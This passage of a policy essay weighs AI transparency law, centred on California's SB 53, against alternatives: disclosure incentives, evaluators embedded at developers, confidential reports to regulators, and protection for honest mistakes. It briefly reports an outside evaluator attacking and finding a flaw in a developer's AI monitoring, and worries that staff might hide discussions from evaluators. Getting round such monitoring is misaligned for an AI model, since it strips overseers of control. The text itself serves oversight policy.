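Many supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to gather information before deciding on stricter rules. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, presented it in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* as a "first-in-the-nation transparency requirement for the largest AI companies". In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, but waiting could leave the public exposed to serious harm. They write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they want developers to publish evidence about risk and the government to verify it.

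This argument is strongest for hard information. Incident reports from ten companies would be useful evidence, but ten unverifiable statements that the risk is low might only show what the companies want the government to believe. Bowen and colleagues would deal with this partly by giving approved government bodies the test results for models with and without safeguards, and by standardising the tests.

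Some supporters of disclosure now think it is too weak by itself. Anthropic backed the transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, now says they are no longer enough, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He wants compulsory tests by qualified outsiders and an agency that can block dangerous models. In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether, when something looks wrong with a model, developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back."

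Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Karpf calls the current race between largely unrestrained companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". His objection is a good reason not to let the leading developers write the tests that they and their competitors must pass, though it doesn't show that Amodei's proposals are wrong.

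Charnock and colleagues, who want more scrutiny, say that legal risk could have "a chilling effect" on voluntary outside assessments, because only the developers that take part face it. They also worry that employees might "self-censor or move sensitive discussions to channels evaluators cannot observe". Schwarcz and colleagues found similar behaviour after data breaches, when lawyers discouraged investigators from writing full reports.

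For AI developers, the warnings about defensive drafting and reduced testing are still mostly predictions. OpenAI's expensive search for past incidents is evidence against the simple claim that the threat of disclosure stops companies from looking for problems. But OpenAI began that search after the Hugging Face attack had already attracted a lot of attention, and a company under less pressure might have chosen not to search.

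### Outside evaluators inside the company

One proposal is to place independent evaluators inside the developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then made a similar promise. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei said embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

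Embedded evaluators would mainly raise the chance of exposing a false statement. In the earlier $2 billion example, each exposure had to cost $25 billion because outsiders caught only one lie in 20. If evaluators caught half of them, each exposure would need to cost only $2.5 billion. Evaluators can also compare the published assessment with what employees say in private, as an auditor can compare a public forecast with an internal budget.

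Outside evaluators can also help when the developer doesn't know the truth. METR found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, during the first assessment of this kind, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of the system. Charnock and colleagues also suggest asking technical staff whether current alignment methods will still work in three, six and twelve months. With a written record of the answers, evaluators could later see whose judgement had been reliable.

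The second assessment was less thorough. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Few organisations can do this work, as Charnock and colleagues note, citing *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

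The evaluator's contract matters as much as its access. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The evaluator would control the text, and the developer could remove only sensitive information. But they also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published, which would again allow it to withhold bad results. If readers didn't know that the assessment had started, they couldn't treat the missing report as a warning.

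### Reporting to the government in confidence

Confidential reports remove some good reasons for silence. A developer can describe a security flaw to a regulator without telling attackers, or explain its training methods without telling competitors. SB 53 already uses this approach for assessments of internal use. A wider version could give the regulator the full test results and the public a summary, as Bowen and colleagues recommend.

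Confidentiality doesn't by itself make a false report riskier for the developer. It keeps the report from customers, researchers and competitors, who might notice a mistake or punish the developer for one. The regulator would therefore need its own experts and the power to inspect records. Otherwise a developer could send the regulator the same reassuring phrases it would have published.

The Medicare case also shows that a government may be slow to act on what it receives. Services Australia didn't see OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, took until the fifth day to confirm the flaw, and informed the prime minister's office on the ninth. Officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. There may have been a good security reason for this, but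 governments can also want to keep a breach quiet to avoid embarrassment. A fixed publication date would limit how long either side could delay.

### Protecting honest mistakes

A law could also protect developers that report honestly and turn out to be wrong. This would encourage disclosure from developers that are silent only because they fear lawsuits, including those still investigating an incident. Kwon's explanation for OpenAI's delay suggests that incomplete knowledge can be a real obstacle. A rule could let a developer send a first report within three days, mark what it doesn't know, and correct the report later without a penalty for the errors.

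Dishonest developers could use the same protection, as with the American safe harbour for forecasts. In the earlier example, a small fall in the cost of lying cancelled nearly all of the benefit of more disclosure by honest firms. SB 53 reduces this problem by protecting a mistaken statement only if it was reasonable as well as sincere.

SB 53's good-faith exemption also applies only to the developer's statements. It wouldn't stop a foreign government from investigating the intrusion itself, or a customer from suing over the damage. Broad immunity for such harm would go too far, because it would give developers less reason to prevent accidents. A narrower law could bar courts from using an incident report as evidence, as the law might for data breach reports, while still letting victims prove their case from other records.

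This protection would work better alongside embedded evaluators. If evaluators had seen the test results before the developer made its statement, they could tell a court whether the developer had made a reasonable mistake or ignored a clear warning. They could also record which tests the developer had refused to run, which would make it harder for a developer to qualify for protection by avoiding tests.
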